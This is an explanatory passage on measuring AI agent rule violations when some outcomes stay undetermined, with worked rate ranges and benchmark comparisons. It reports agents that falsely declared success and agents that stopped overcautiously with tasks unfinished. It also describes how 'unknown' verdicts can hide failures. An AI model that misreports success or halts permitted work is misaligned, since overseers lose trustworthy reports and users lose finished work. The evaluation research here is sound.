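The comparison favours ADF-EA because its developers wrote the situations and defined which calls were forbidden, and because the simulated service ignored idempotency keys, which the algorithm of Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues relies on. That algorithm reached the physical goal in all 14 situations, but partly through repeated calls that ADF-EA would have blocked.

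Stopping can leave a task unfinished, as a test in a simulated home showed. A language model had to put an object into a container and close the container. In three runs the placement succeeded, but the test hid the evidence. ADF-EA blocked all four attempts to repeat the placement. It also blocked closing the container, because that step depended on a confirmed placement. All three agents stopped with the container open, although closing it would have finished the task. In a separate scripted run, the evidence arrived with the second observation, and ADF-EA then allowed the closing step without a second placement.

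The restrictions did not stop agents from finishing feasible tasks in another simulation, where they had to operate a light, a door and a lock. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agents finished all nine feasible runs both with and without ADF-EA. They falsely declared success in 6 of 18 runs without ADF-EA and in none with it. ADF-EA raised the number of model calls from 89 to 118 because blocked agents kept making proposals.

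### Rates that include undetermined runs

Evaluators face the same uncertainty when they count verdicts. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 runs against a rule and finds that 900 satisfied it, 40 violated it and 60 are undetermined. The violation rate could be anywhere from 4% (40 / 1,000), if none of the 60 broke the rule, to 10% (100 / 1,000), if all of them did.

An evaluator who drops the 60 undetermined runs reports a violation rate of 40 / 940, or 4.3%. This rate is right only if the undetermined runs break the rule as often as the others. Manski calls such an assumption "missing at random" and considers it rarely credible outside ideal experiments.

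It is especially doubtful for agents, because the event that hides an outcome can also cause the violation. In Limbo, frontier models made no duplicates in fault-free episodes but duplicated the write in 56% of episodes with a late commit. If all 60 undetermined runs had late commits and the same rate applied, about 34 would be violations, and the true rate would be 7.4%. But agents that never repeated a write after a late commit caused almost no duplicates. If the 60 runs came from such agents, the true rate would be close to 4%, and dropping the runs would slightly overstate it.

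If 6% of runs are always undetermined, the range stays six points wide however many runs the evaluator adds. Sampling error adds uncertainty at both ends of the range, but it shrinks with more runs. With 1,000 runs, it adds roughly one point below the 4% and two above the 10%.

Undetermined runs can also leave it unclear which of two agents has the lower violation rate. Suppose a second agent has 60 violations in 1,000 runs and no undetermined ones, a rate of 6%. The first agent's rate could then be anywhere from 2 percentage points lower to 4 points higher. Dropping the first agent's undetermined runs would put its rate at 4.3% and make it look better. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026), a study of how systems compress an agent's context, calculates such ranges for the difference between two systems and keeps every planned run in the denominator.

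When few outcomes are missing, an evaluator can score them both ways, as successes and as failures. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) did this with the one missing outcome among 720 runs in one of its experiments. Counting it as a success instead of a failure changed the measured effect by 0.42 percentage points.

### Evaluation software with an "unknown" result

*AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) describes evaluation software that marks each check PASS, FAIL, PARTIAL, UNKNOWN or INVALID. INVALID covers evidence that doesn't belong to the run or the task. The software combines requirements as Kleene's table for "and" does, so an agent that demonstrably refunded the wrong order fails even if the log doesn't show whether it sent the email. An older component that Gao used in a separate study could return UNKNOWN in such a case, which would hide the violation.

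Gao carried out 32 runs, many of them repeats or variants of the same few simulated tasks, in which agents dealt with permissions, refunds and unclear requests. Of the 30 completed runs, 23 passed, two failed and five were unknown. The pass rate is 92% among the 25 decided runs, and between 76.7% and 93.3% among all 30, depending on how the unknown runs are counted. A simpler check that looked only at the goal marked all five unknown runs as failures, although the agents had asked for a clarification that never came. Gao warns that the range is not a true bound on the success rate, because the task's requirements were incomplete without the clarification. It would be a true bound only if every run had a definite answer, even one nobody knows, and the verdicts on the decided runs were correct. The range also leaves out the two interrupted runs. Counting them as unknown would widen it to 72–94%.

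In a second test, Gao removed evidence from finished runs whose results were known. Agents had handled the requested return correctly in 187 of 192 simulated shop conversations (97.4%). Gao copied these conversations without the fields the checker needed. The original checker marked all 192 copies as failed, while a version that accounted for missing fields marked them all as unknown. When Gao removed evidence from only 96 copies, chosen at random, the range of possible success rates was 47.9% to 97.9%, which includes the true rate.

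Existing benchmarks also have this problem. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* compares the scores that benchmarks assign with what their saved records support.

| Benchmark | Score assigned | Range the records support | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-retail (shop service) | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
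| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |

AndroidWorld's range is wide because many records lack the phone's final state. For AgentDojo and tau3-retail, the assigned score lies above the range. The top of the range already counts every unknown run as a success, so the records must contradict some of the successes that the benchmarks counted.

### Keeping "unknown" from hiding failures

Adding an "undetermined" verdict to pass and fail could let agents avoid failing grades. If a developer's software logs too little, runs that violate rules are marked undetermined instead of failed. An agent that stops whenever it is in doubt also breaks few rules, because it does little.

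Reporting the full range removes the reward for poor logging. Suppose the developer in the 1,000-run example stops recording refund numbers, and 30 of the 40 violations become undetermined. Dropping undetermined runs would give a violation rate of 10 / 910, or 1.1%, instead of 4.3%. But the upper end of the range stays at 10%, because it counts undetermined runs as violations. An evaluator who accepts an agent only if the upper end is low enough gives the developer a reason to log more.

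But judging by the upper end alone would also penalise an agent when a service offers no way to learn an outcome. The evaluator can instead score undetermined runs separately, by cause, and set a limit on them. If the agent could have looked up the outcome but didn't, the run should count against the agent. If the log lacked a necessary field, the developer should add it. With a limit of, say, 2%, the example's 60 undetermined runs would leave the agent without a grade until the developer or the evaluator had settled more of them.

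The evaluator can settle some cases by inspecting the systems directly. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for agents that improve their own work, in which an evaluating model records satisfied, violated and unresolved requirements and uses tools to examine files and application data. Without these inspections, the pass rate fell from 37.0% to 34.3% on a set of office workflows and from 49.5% to 46.0% on banking tasks. These drops are not much larger than the variation between repeated experiments.

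Excessive caution needs its own measure, because an overly cautious agent can still leave a clear log. The ADF-EA comparison counted unnecessary stops and finished tasks as well as forbidden calls. A method that always stopped would have made no forbidden calls and correctly handled the three situations that required stopping, but it would have finished none of the other 14.
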